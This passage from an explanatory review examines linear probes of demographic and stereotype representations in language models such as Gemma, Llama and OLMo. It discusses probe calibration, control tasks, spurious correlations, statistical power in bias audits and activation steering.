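- **Probes.** They trained these on the greetings alone, with an extra "no information" class for greetings that state no identity. The probes reached 100% accuracy on held-out greetings. Since they never saw a stereotyped topic in training, they couldn't have learned the stereotypes from their labels.
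- **Surprisal.** This is −log P(word), so it is low for words that the model is likely to write. The researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" and recorded which group's name had the lowest surprisal. They took the probe readings after the same words.
- **Direct questions.** An example is "What is my race?"
- **Indirect questions.** These ask for something that depends on the user's group, such as a story about a festival from the user's culture. The researchers used keywords to find answers that named exactly one group.

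### Stereotyped topics without a stated identity

The table gives the share of probe readings that indicated each group at the end of the conversation, first with neutral topics and then with topics stereotypical of that group.

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 5.4% |
| Black | 28.1% → 87.0% | 0% → 13.2% | 0% → 0% |
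| Female | 35.6% → 92.6% | 0.1% → 20.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 60.6% → 71.9% | 0.3% → 10.9% | 1.5% → 10.5% |

Gemma's changes are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Its gender probe classified the user as male or female in 96% of neutral cases, so it rarely returned "no information" even before any stereotype appeared. Llama's results are easier to interpret because its race and gender probes almost never assigned the user to a group when the topics were neutral.

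The topics changed what OLMo was likely to write next, even though its probe results were zero. "Female" had the lowest surprisal of the gender terms in 16.4% of its neutral conversations and in 74.4% of those with stereotypically female topics.

The neutral conversations don't perfectly match the stereotyped ones. The researchers had only six neutral items and no neutral character traits, so the neutral users repeat themselves and never mention being teased by their families. These differences could cause some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain why mentioning miso soup raises the "Asian" reading in particular.

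When a user asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of conversations. Llama named the group more often when the question was indirect. It named Hispanic people in 34.3% of its answers after stereotypically Hispanic topics and never after neutral ones, and it named Asian people in 25.8% of its answers after stereotypically Asian topics and 2.1% after neutral ones. Gemma named Asian people in only 0.2% of its answers after the Asian topics, even though its probe classified almost all of those users as Asian. The size of a probe's response is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's answers will change.

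Keyword counting explains part of that gap. Gemma sometimes wrote about a suitable festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming a group, and the count missed those answers. But some of the answers it included may reflect the subject of the conversation rather than an inference about the user, as with film recommendations after a mention of Kwanzaa. For example, after a conversation full of Asian topics, Llama set its festival story among Korean street food and K-pop.

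### Topics that clash with a stated identity

If a man says that he is a man and then asks about clothing design, his question is no reason to doubt what he said. But even when users had stated their gender, Llama's probe classified women as male in 38.6% of cases when they discussed stereotypically male topics, compared with 0.4% when the topics were neutral. It classified men as female in 28.6% of cases after stereotypically female topics.

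Neplenbroek and colleagues describe this as Llama implicitly assigning the wrong gender, but Llama's answers were much more accurate than the probe's readings. When those same women asked what their gender was, Llama answered correctly 97.6% of the time. In answers to indirect questions, it named only men in 6.1% of cases, about 3 percentage points more than with neutral topics. Llama clearly still had the information that the user was a woman and used it in its answers.

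Stereotyped topics affected Gemma more. When white users talked about Asian topics, its probe classified them as Asian in 68% of cases and as white in 32%. If a topic's stereotype conflicted with the user's stated gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions named the stereotyped gender 8–26% of the time, 8 to 20 points more than with neutral topics. When asked directly about race, however, Gemma correctly repeated Black users' stated race in 71.6% of neutral conversations, but in only 26.4% after Asian topics and 18.0% after Hispanic ones. It never named the stereotyped group instead.

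Recency may account for some of these readings. The user states their identity once at the start, while the stereotyped topics fill the six rounds just before the reading. A probe that mostly responds to recent words would produce the same pattern. Moving the introduction to the end would test this.

### Steering towards an identity or towards none

The researchers also tried to counteract the stereotypes by steering the model. While it answered the test questions, they added N·w to its activations at ten layers, where w is the probe's weight vector for a target class and N sets the strength of the steering.

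Steering towards the stated identity usually gave that identity the lowest surprisal. In Gemma, "male" had the lowest surprisal for 51% of men who discussed stereotypically female topics before steering, and for 100% after. For non-binary users who discussed stereotypically male topics, their stated gender had the lowest surprisal in 0% of cases before steering and 98% after. The paper reports that the share after steering was above 77% for every combination, but its detailed results include three combinations for Gemma at 69–72%.

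However, this steering doesn't restore the answers a user would have received without the stereotypes. Of Gemma's indirect answers to men, 56.5% named only men when the topics were neutral and 46.4% did when the topics were stereotypically female. Steering raised the figure to 81.4%, well above the neutral level. Someone who mentions once that he is a man may not want most replies to focus on it. Much stronger steering also ruined the text, and one story ended up repeating the word "son".

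Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, though it is the more useful goal because most users never state their identity. The share of Llama's indirect answers that named Hispanic people rose from 34.3% to 42.0% after topics associated with Hispanic people, and the share of OLMo's that named Black people rose from 32.5% to 43.8% after topics associated with Black people. Some other shares fell, including those for Gemma's gendered answers, but none by more than about 7 points.

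A likely reason is that adding one direction doesn't remove another. When researchers steer towards "no information", the probe's score for "Hispanic" changes by

N × (w_Hispanic · w_none)

which is zero if the two weight vectors are at right angles. The "Hispanic" part of the activation then stays exactly as it was. The training data may also be to blame. The examples of "no information" were greetings like "Good morning", so their direction may represent the start of a conversation as much as the absence of facts about the user.

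### Which small edits move the readings

*What gives you away*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies the method to much smaller changes. It starts with 48 neutral messages written for the study, on subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, and edits them one feature at a time, with help from the chatbot Claude, to make 520 minimal pairs. The main model is Llama-3.2 3B. The probes follow TalkTuner's design and cover age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

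For each edit, the author measured the change in the probe's score in logits. A logit is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the probe gives, and it equals the probe's weighted sum before conversion to a probability. The z-scores below compare the average change with that of random edits.

| Attribute | Edits with the largest effects |
|---|---|
| Gender | Emoji (z = 23.4), stated facts about the user (14.2), emotional framing (11.8), slang (8.9), changes to capitals, punctuation or spelling (7.0) |
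| Education | More complex grammar (7.2), stated facts (6.8) |
| Socioeconomic status | Stated facts, price words such as "cheapest", slang |
| Mood | Emotional framing, emoji, slang |

Switching from American to British spelling or expanding contractions ("I'm" to "I am") had almost no effect on any attribute, which shows that the probes don't respond to just any change in wording. But typing errors lowered the predicted level of education in 8% of pairs, and removing capitals or punctuation did so in 7%. These lower predictions would penalise people for how they type, a problem similar to the one with the competence probe and African American Language.

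Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. When the emoji was in the middle of the message instead of at the end, 89% of the change remained across the gender and socioeconomic tests, so the effect wasn't due to the emoji being next to the token that the probe reads. Copying activations from one message of a pair into the other, layer by layer, showed that the emoji's influence started at the edited position and typically reached the last token around layer 16, compared with layer 6 for expanded contractions.

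Emojis moved the probe by 0.62 logits on average. A shift of that size towards female lowers a 0.94 probability of male to about 0.89. The z-score for emojis is as high as 23.4 partly because random edits hardly moved the probe (0.035 logits on average).

The post's most striking example is far from typical. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding one emoji moves the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, a shift of about 4.2 logits, which is nearly seven times the average. The response also emphasises anxiety and reassurance more. When the author kept the emoji but steered the model back towards male, the anxious framing disappeared. But the steering took the reading to 0.998 male, far above that of the original message. Steering towards male may also make any response less soothing. Steering the message without an emoji towards female would have been a useful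 comparison. The author offers the case as a single demonstration and warns against generalising from it.

### Agreement across four models

The author retrained the probes on the same three models that Neplenbroek and colleagues used and repeated all 520 comparisons. These covered 50 combinations of ten kinds of edit and five attributes. Across the combinations, the rank correlation with the original model was 0.91 for Gemma, 0.88 for the larger Llama and 0.92 for OLMo. For each of the 31 combinations where the author compared directions, the direction was the same in all the models. The size of the results varied more. For emojis and gender, the z-score was 22.4 in Gemma, 9.9 in the larger Llama and 9.4 in OLMo.

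This agreement is impressive, but it may come more from the probes' training conversations than from the models. All four sets of probes were probably trained on the same artificial conversations, so they would share any caricature in that data. For instance, if the chatbot that wrote the conversations gave emojis mostly to female users, every probe would learn to treat emojis as female, whichever model it was reading. Counting the emojis in the training data would be an easy check. Retraining the probes on messages from real users with known genders would be a better one, and would also help show how accurate the readings are.

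### Readings with a misplaced zero

Both studies contain probe readings that seem implausible. After six rounds of conversation about things like bread, water and watching films, with no hint of the user's age, the probe classified the user as a child in 100% of cases for Gemma and 90.4% for Llama, but only 0.9% for OLMo. Neplenbroek and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. The scripts may sound childish, since few adults would name bread as their favourite food. Or the probes, which were trained only on greetings, may be badly calibrated for longer conversations.

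The readings don't establish that Gemma treats everyone as a child. Changes in the readings are more informative. Topics associated with teenagers raised the "teenager" reading from 0% to 41.8% in Gemma and to 20.3% in Llama, so the age probes do respond to relevant cues. But Gemma's "child" reading was already at 100% and couldn't rise further, so the figure can't show whether topics associated with children had any effect.

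Logits have no such ceiling, which makes the gender readings in *What gives you away* easier to analyse. Positive values mean male.

| Message | Probability of male | Logit | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.94 | +2.75 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | +5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 0 | −2.75 |

Readers of the post were baffled that a probe could give a self-described mother an even chance of being a man. "Mum" also appears to have far more influence than "dad", shifting the probability by 0.44 compared with less than 0.06. In logits, however, the two words have equal and opposite effects. The probe responds sensibly to both, but its starting point is strongly male.

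Subtracting the neutral score removes this offset. With weights w and constant b, the difference between an edited message h′ and the original h is

(w·h′ + b) − (w·h + b) = w·(h′ − h)

The constant cancels, so a misplaced zero doesn't affect the result. Relative to the neutral message, "dad" corresponds to a probability of 0.94 and "mum" to 0.06.

The offset also affects how often an edit changes the predicted category. In the same study, adding luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but adding budget words changed it in only 1 of 16. The author wonders whether the model's training causes this difference. A simpler explanation is that neutral messages lie closer to the upper boundary, so a smaller change is enough to cross it. Comparing the average changes in logits would show which explanation is right.

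### Whose default is it?

One commenter on the post suggested that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model. The author replied that the probes shouldn't be biased towards men, because their training data contained equal numbers of men and women and the original probes were 94% accurate. The author also asked the model whether the user was male or female after a single neutral message, and it answered "male" 78% of the time. Further tests showed a stronger male bias in the probe, at 85%, and the author accepted that the probe could account for some of the bias.

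The commenter's objection is stronger than the reply suggests. Balanced training data puts the probe's zero between typical male and typical female conversations, but a message with no gender cues won't necessarily score zero. If the artificial women used emojis and talked about feminine topics while many of the artificial men wrote plainly, the probe would score a plain message as male. The model's own answers are better evidence of a male default in the model, but it had to guess because the question offered only two options.

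Other readings from neutral conversations also suggest that defaults depend on the method. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, the gender term with the lowest surprisal was "female" in every neutral conversation. For race, it was "white" in nearly every neutral conversation with Llama, but "black" in 98% of those with Gemma and 94% of those with OLMo. Some of these words are probably more likely to follow the added sentence whatever the user has said, which would mean that surprisal can have a misplaced zero too. This explanation is more plausible than two of the models classifying almost everyone who likes bread as Black.

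Comparing differences solves only part of the problem. *What gives you away* reports that "My husband and I" reads as more male than "My wife and I", by about 0.56 logits, and that both phrases read as more male than a neutral message. Yet "I have a husband" reads as female. The author suggests that the gender of a person the user mentions can carry over to the user, depending on the phrasing. A constant offset could not produce this result, because the difference points toward male when most people who have a husband are women. Edits that change only a distractor, such as the gender of someone the user mentions, while the user stays the same can therefore test whether a probe measures what its name suggests.

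## What a probe's success or failure shows: controls and statistics

A probe can predict its labels almost perfectly while responding to something other than the concept it is meant to detect. It can also fail when the model represents that concept clearly. Computational linguists have studied misleading successes since at least 2019, but the statistics of failure have had less attention.

### Control tasks and selectivity

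In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a control task that assigns a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

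| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the neural network could have memorised most of its answers. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

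*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a flaw in this method. The random tags depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information, so a good score on the control task is not due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how few bits are needed to encode the labels for someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it eventually becomes accurate.

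Studies of social content often use a simpler control, which is to shuffle the labels of individual texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shuffles the training labels and leaves the test labels alone. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* reports that its probes averaged 0.494–0.498 after shuffling, which is chance. This is a much weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. In their task, words from the training data appear again in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. With shuffled labels, nothing a probe memorises helps it on new texts, so almost any probe will score about 0.5. A higher score would reveal a mistake, such as the same text appearing in both the training and test data.

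A closer equivalent would shuffle labels by group or trait. For example, Deas and McKeown trained their warmth probes on messages by users with 131 different traits. A researcher could randomly label each trait "warm" or "cold", give all of a trait's messages the same label, train a new probe on them, and test it on new messages by users with the same traits. If the new probe did nearly as well as the original, the original's score might come from recognising individual traits.

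No kind of shuffling can separate two properties that always occur together. In *Tracing Stereotypes*, a typical item describes a grandson and grandfather booking a cab by phone and says the grandson struggled with the app. The researchers added either the correct answer ("grandson") or the stereotyped one ("grandfather") and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The probes' F1 peaked at 0.85–0.90 in the three main models. But the stereotyped answer was always wrong, so a probe that detected contradictions would have done just as well. Adding items in which the stereotyped answer is correct would help show whether the probes detected stereotypes or contradictions.

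### Comparing a probe with the text

Garg's results for TalkTuner showed how much a simple text classifier can achieve without a language model's activations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tests whether the activations of 22 models reveal how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. A classifier that used only word counts scored 78.9, higher than the probes. Combining the two lowered the score by 5.6 points, and none of the 22 models improved on word counts alone.

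The same probes beat a weaker baseline by 11.3 points. That baseline used only the claim's length, its number of hedges and how common its words were. If the paper had used no other baseline, it could have reported that the activations contain something beyond the surface of the text. Beating a text baseline therefore means little unless we know how good the baseline is.

A probe can also outperform a text classifier because the classifier didn't receive all the relevant text. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Gemma model write 270 introductions to research articles in the voice of British or Chinese academics. Their probe identified the persona's nationality in all 54 held-out texts. But when they compared the linguistic features of the full texts, they found no significant differences by nationality. They conclude that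 the model encodes cultural patterns of writing that don't clearly appear in its output.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt stated the nationality. Jackson and colleagues used activations only from the generated words, but attention carries information from the prompt to those positions, so the probe may have detected the word "British" or "Chinese" from several sentences earlier. Their text classifier received only the generated introductions. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, and neither can testing on new families of topics, because the personas were the same in every family. Running the finished introductions through the model again without the prompt would remove the stated nationality. Deas and McKeown did this with their role-played messages.

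### Why an accurate probe may still take a shortcut

A probe can rely on a correlated property even when the property it is meant to detect is enough to get every answer right. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

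Suppose a model's activations have one number for the writer's gender and another for whether a job is stereotypically female or male, and a probe is trained on four texts to predict gender.

| Writer | Gender value | Job value | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Man | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

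The gender value alone sorts all four texts correctly, including the two whose writers have jobs that go against the stereotype. But if the probe uses only gender, the nearest texts are 1 unit from the boundary. With equal weights on gender and job, every text is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 units away, and no other weighting puts the nearest text farther away. The probe therefore weights job as heavily as gender. A new text by a woman with the values (0.5, −1) scores −0.5, so the probe labels her a man. TalkTuner's probes made a similar mistake with women who mentioned camping and outdoor activities, although nobody has shown that it had the same cause.

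To measure such shortcuts, Kumar and colleagues look at the texts in which the usual correlation breaks. If A is the probe's accuracy on those texts, and A* is the accuracy of a probe trained without the correlation, their spuriousness score is

|1 − A/A*|

If a gender probe is 60% accurate for people in jobs that go against the stereotype, and the cleaner probe is 90% accurate, the spuriousness score is 0.33. Average accuracy over all texts could hide the difference, because most people in the data fit the stereotype.

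### Two perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an even simpler argument against relying on AUC. Let T be the target, such as whether a biography describes a surgeon (1) or a nurse (0). Let N be a nuisance attribute, such as whether the person is a man (1) or a woman (0). One probe's score equals T. Another's equals T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, the scores are

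| Biography | T | T + 0.4N |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1.4 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0.4 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every surgeon above every nurse, so both have a perfect AUC of 1. But changing a nurse from a woman to a man raises the mixed score by 0.4 and does not change the pure score. AUC would not reveal this difference, however much test data of the same kind were added.

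Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users take it to measure. Part of the evidence is discriminant, which means that the score shouldn't depend on a related property once the target is held fixed. Klein measures this in two main ways. One calculates how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target, such as gender among nurses only. The other edits the text and computes

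sensitivity = (average change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (average difference in score between the target classes)

The sensitivity is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training data. For the mixed score above, it is 0.4, the same as α.

### Surgeons and nurses

Klein tested this with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using real biographies of surgeons and nurses. In the training samples, 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women, close to the 85% and 91% in the full dataset. Klein trained 70 probes per model, using three standard methods at seven depths with various settings. Another language model then edited the test biographies, swapping only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.

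Nearly all the probes did equally well on AUC, the usual standard. The best scored 0.998, and 65 of Qwen's 70 probes were statistically equivalent to it. Yet changing only the person's gender moved these 65 probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. For Gemma, the range was 11% to 33%. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect, so the probes weren't simply unstable.

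Because most surgeons in the data are men, gender is real evidence about occupation. A probe that uses gender is therefore justified for guessing someone's job, but not for studying stereotypes. A researcher who found that the "surgeon" score rises for men might conclude that the model associates men with surgery, when the probe had learned the association from its own training labels. The same applies to a competence probe whose competent examples are mostly men.

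The training data appear to cause most of the problem. When half of the surgeons and half of the nurses in the training samples were women, the best probes' average response to gender edits fell to between −0.08 and 0.05. Product reviews provide an even clearer test, because writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so words like "I" are almost useless for predicting sentiment. When Klein chose training reviews in which the two were strongly correlated, adding or removing these words moved the better probes' sentiment scores by a median of 12–17% of the class gap. The connection between emojis and female users in *What gives you away* could also come from a correlation specific to the training data.

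Balancing the training data doesn't always stop a probe for one trait from responding to another. In restaurant reviews, Klein tried to measure opinions of the service separately from opinions of the food. When the probes were trained on correlated data, rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score by 54–83% of the class gap in Qwen's most accurate probes. With balanced training data, it still moved the score by 2–28% of the gap in the best probes. The directions for good food and good service overlap in the activations, with cosines of 0.65–0.83. Warmth and competence may overlap in the same way, because both are forms of approval. Deas and McKeown paired every warmth trait with every competence trait, which balances the labels but doesn't prevent the two directions from overlapping.

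### Choosing a better probe

Researchers usually keep the probe with the highest accuracy on a development set, separate from the final test data. Klein compared this with choosing the probe that best separates the target classes in texts that break the correlation, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. This requires labels for the nuisance variable, here gender, but no edited texts. A probe that labeled every woman a surgeon and every man a nurse would also separate these texts perfectly, so the criterion only makes sense for probes that are accurate overall.

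Researchers can also erase the nuisance variable before fitting the probe. Klein did this by subtracting from the activations the average difference between men and women within each occupation. The table gives the chosen probe's sensitivity after training on correlated data, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Target (nuisance) | Most accurate | Best on texts that break the correlation | Same, with erased probes included |
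|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation (gender) | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Service (food) | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Review sentiment (first person) | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Review sentiment (negation) | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

When erased probes were included, choosing a probe using the texts that break the correlation removed most of the response to gender and lowered AUC by only 0.007 at most, on average. This method works only for nuisance variables that the researcher has thought of and labelled. For example, a surgeon probe could pass the gender test and still respond to seniority or prestige.

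The edited texts are also imperfect. The model that wrote the edits to the biographies and product reviews was also one of the two judges that checked them, and the judges often disagreed about which edits to accept. These problems matter less for gender, where the edits are simple and both judges accepted 93% of them. Klein's results are also about what a probe's score responds to in a text, not whether the model uses that information.

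### Predicting activations instead of labels

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts activations from several sets of features at once:

activation ≈ constant + B₁ × (features 1) + B₂ × (features 2) + …

Each B is a table of weights. The researchers measure how much variation in the activations the regression leaves unexplained. They then remove one set of features, refit the regression and measure again. The increase in unexplained variation is what that set explains beyond the others.

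Encoding probes can give very different results from decoding probes. In one speech model, removing the features for sounds reduced the encoding probe's performance more than removing the speaker's identity, even though ordinary decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. In another version of the model, trained to recognise speakers, sounds explained almost none of the variation in the top layers, although ordinary probes could still decode them there.

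For impressions, the features could be a message's warmth as rated by people, its length, its politeness and its topic. If adding warmth to the other three explained no more of the variation, a successful warmth probe would probably be relying on those three. The method can control only for features that the researcher includes, and if two features are nearly identical, removing either one will make little difference. Even if warmth occupied one direction among thousands and explained a tiny share of the variation, it could still affect how the model replies.

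### When most texts contain no clue

A low score has different possible causes. The model may not represent the property, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The researcher may have defined the property badly, as with the black and white stones in the Othello model. The texts may also be too few or contain too few clues to the property.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse the effects of having too few texts or clues. They imagine an auditor who probes the same model for gender on three sets of sentences. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe gets an AUC of 1. On a more realistic collection, in which about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, it gets 0.70. With a hundred sentences and even fewer clues, it gets 0.55, which could easily be chance.

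Two quantities set the best AUC that any probe could achieve under their assumptions. One is the fraction α of texts that carry a demographic marker, such as "he" or "elderly". (This α has nothing to do with the one in Klein's mixed score.) The other is the separation s between the two groups of marked texts. If Δ is the difference between the groups' average activations and Σ describes how activation values vary together within each group, then

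s = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

With a single activation value, s is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Hai and Li assume that the marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread. Unmarked texts lie midway between them, and their labels are random. The best possible AUC is then

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model. The formula follows from the definition of AUC, which compares a random positive text with a random negative one. Both carry a marker with probability α². Exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and since an unmarked text lies halfway between the groups, the distance to it is only half as large. With probability (1 − α)², neither has a marker and the probe can only guess.

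For α = 0.3 and s = 8, both values of Φ are nearly 1, so the result is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.245, or about 0.75. For s = 1, the result is 0.09 × 0.760 + 0.42 × 0.638 + 0.245, or about 0.58.

| Separation s | All texts marked | 30% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Once s exceeds about 4, the AUC on fully marked texts is 1 whether the representation is strong or extremely strong. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes for stated identities were 100% accurate, so they are probably in this range. If only one text in ten mentions gender, an AUC of 0.59 may be the best possible result, even for a model that represents gender almost perfectly. Under these assumptions, a more flexible probe can't do better, because the unmarked texts contain no information about gender.

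### The smallest detectable signal

An auditor also needs enough texts to distinguish a real signal from luck. If a probe is useless, its AUC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative test texts still varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋))

For 50 texts of each kind, this is 0.058. Suppose that the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.64 and 0.84, so the true AUC must exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 × 0.058 = 0.144. Hai and Li convert this into the smallest detectable fraction of marked texts,

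α* ≈ 2.05 × (1.64 + 0.84) / (s√n)

For s = 1 and n = 100, α* is about 0.51, so roughly half the texts must carry a marker. The formula is an approximation for small s. As s grows, it wrongly implies that α* can fall towards zero, because even a perfect probe has to guess on unmarked texts. The values in the last column come from solving the full AUC formula for 100 texts.

| Separation s | Approximate α* | α* from the full formula |
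|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The approximation is good for s = 1 but far too optimistic for s = 8 or more, and every separation that Hai and Li measured in a language model with their main set of sentences was above 8. If an auditor expects s = 8 and markers in 5% of texts, the approximation gives a test set of about 160 texts, while the full formula gives about 875. Hai and Li include only the approximation in their abstract, although they acknowledge in their results that the threshold stops depending on s when s is large, and they use the full formula in their practical advice.

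Even the full formula is optimistic, because it describes the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, probes fitted to data needed a fraction of marked texts about 2 to 2.5 times as large as the theory predicted. With s = 1 and 100 texts, an audit could therefore easily fail even if every text carried a marker. Such a failure would show that the audit was too small, not that the model is unbiased.

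Repeating an analysis doesn't make the sample larger. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, splitting the same texts into training and test sets in five different ways. When they treated the five results as independent, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 22–37% of the time. Deas and McKeown's comparison of dialects may have a similar problem, because it relies on five probe variants.

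### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested their formulas on BERT, Qwen2.5 7B and four sizes of GPT-2. For each of gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "young employee" and "elderly employee". They also wrote 680 neutral sentences with words such as "person" and labeled them at random.

The AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute when every sentence contained markers. It fell to 0.67–0.73, slightly below the predicted maximum of about 0.75, when 30% of 300 sentences contained them. Across nine fractions of marked sentences, the predictions had a median error of 0.015.

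This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the predictions barely depended on the measured separations. For any s above about 6.6, the formula gives nearly the same curve, ½ + α(2 − α)/2. Much of the result also follows arithmetically from the random labels, which no probe can predict. Combinations with larger separations did tend to have higher AUCs when 30% of sentences were marked (a rank correlation of 0.85), which is some evidence that s itself is informative. But artificial sentences exaggerate the separation. When a language model paraphrased some of the pairs in more natural wording, s fell by about half or more, for example from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen.

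Most real conversations contain only weak hints about the user's demographics, and some contain none. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that their probes barely beat the baselines on conversations with real users. They also had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guess the users' demographics from the conversations. It did better than always choosing the largest group for gender and English proficiency, but not for the other attributes. For age, its F1 was 0.505, compared with 0.528 for always choosing the largest group. The conversations probably contained little evidence about most attributes, so the weak probe scores don't show much about what the smaller models could infer from clearer clues.

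### A gender marker is not a stereotype

A probe that separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" only shows that the activations distinguish "he" from "she", although Hai and Li describe their imaginary auditor as checking a model for gender stereotypes. A model needs that distinction to choose the right pronoun in the next sentence, so even a model with no stereotypes would have it, and its absence would be a sign of poor English rather than fairness. Detecting a stereotype requires evidence that the activations connect gender with something else, such as nursing, in a text that doesn't state the person's gender.

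Hai and Li do look for such a connection in one of their additional tests. They applied the gender probe, which they had trained only on marked sentences, to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, nine dominated by men and seven by women. The probe separated the two kinds of occupation with an AUC of 0.69–0.87, depending on the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same transfer method. This result is much better evidence of gendered associations than the perfect scores on marked sentences.

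The reported p-values, all below 0.00003, overstate the evidence because they treat the 160 sentences as independent. Ten sentences about nurses mostly test the same association ten times. If each occupation counts only once, the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUC is √(17 / (12 × 9 × 7)), or about 0.15. An AUC of 0.87 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but 0.69 would not. The six models don't provide six independent tests either, because they were all tested on the same occupations.

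Hai and Li also trained probes directly on the neutral sentences to predict whether men or women dominate the occupation. The probes reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, and Hai and Li concluded that the activations fully encode the occupational stereotype. But the cross-validation kept together only sentences with the same occupation and the same wording, so a probe could train on one sentence about nurses and be tested on another. With hundreds of activation values and only 16 occupations, a probe could probably learn any division of the occupations, including one by the first letter of their names. Giving each occupation a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would show whether it could. Testing the probe on occupations left out of its training would be a better check.

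### Checks for a stereotype probe

- The claim names the model, the layer, the definition of the stereotype and the dataset, as Lee and colleagues recommend.
- The probe works on groups, traits or occupations that were absent from its training data, and it does much better than a probe trained on random labels for whole groups.
- It outperforms a strong text classifier that has access to everything the model read, including the prompt.
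- Its score changes little when an edit alters only a likely nuisance, such as length, dialect or general pleasantness, and it remains accurate on examples that go against the usual correlation.
- It detects the association in texts that don't state the group, or don't state the stereotyped trait, so that a word like "she" can't account for the result.
- The statistics count independent groups or people rather than repeated sentences, and they allow for the number of layers and probes that the researchers tried.
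- If the probe finds nothing, a calculation shows that the test was large enough to detect an effect of the size that matters.

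## Evidence from interventions on the model's activations

A probe could pass all these checks and still detect information that the model never uses. Steering and erasure test whether the model uses it.

### Steering and erasure

Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to an activation h:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Erasure removes the part of the activation that lies along w:

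h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

After this operation, called a projection, w·h′ is zero for every text, so a probe with weights w gives every text the same score.

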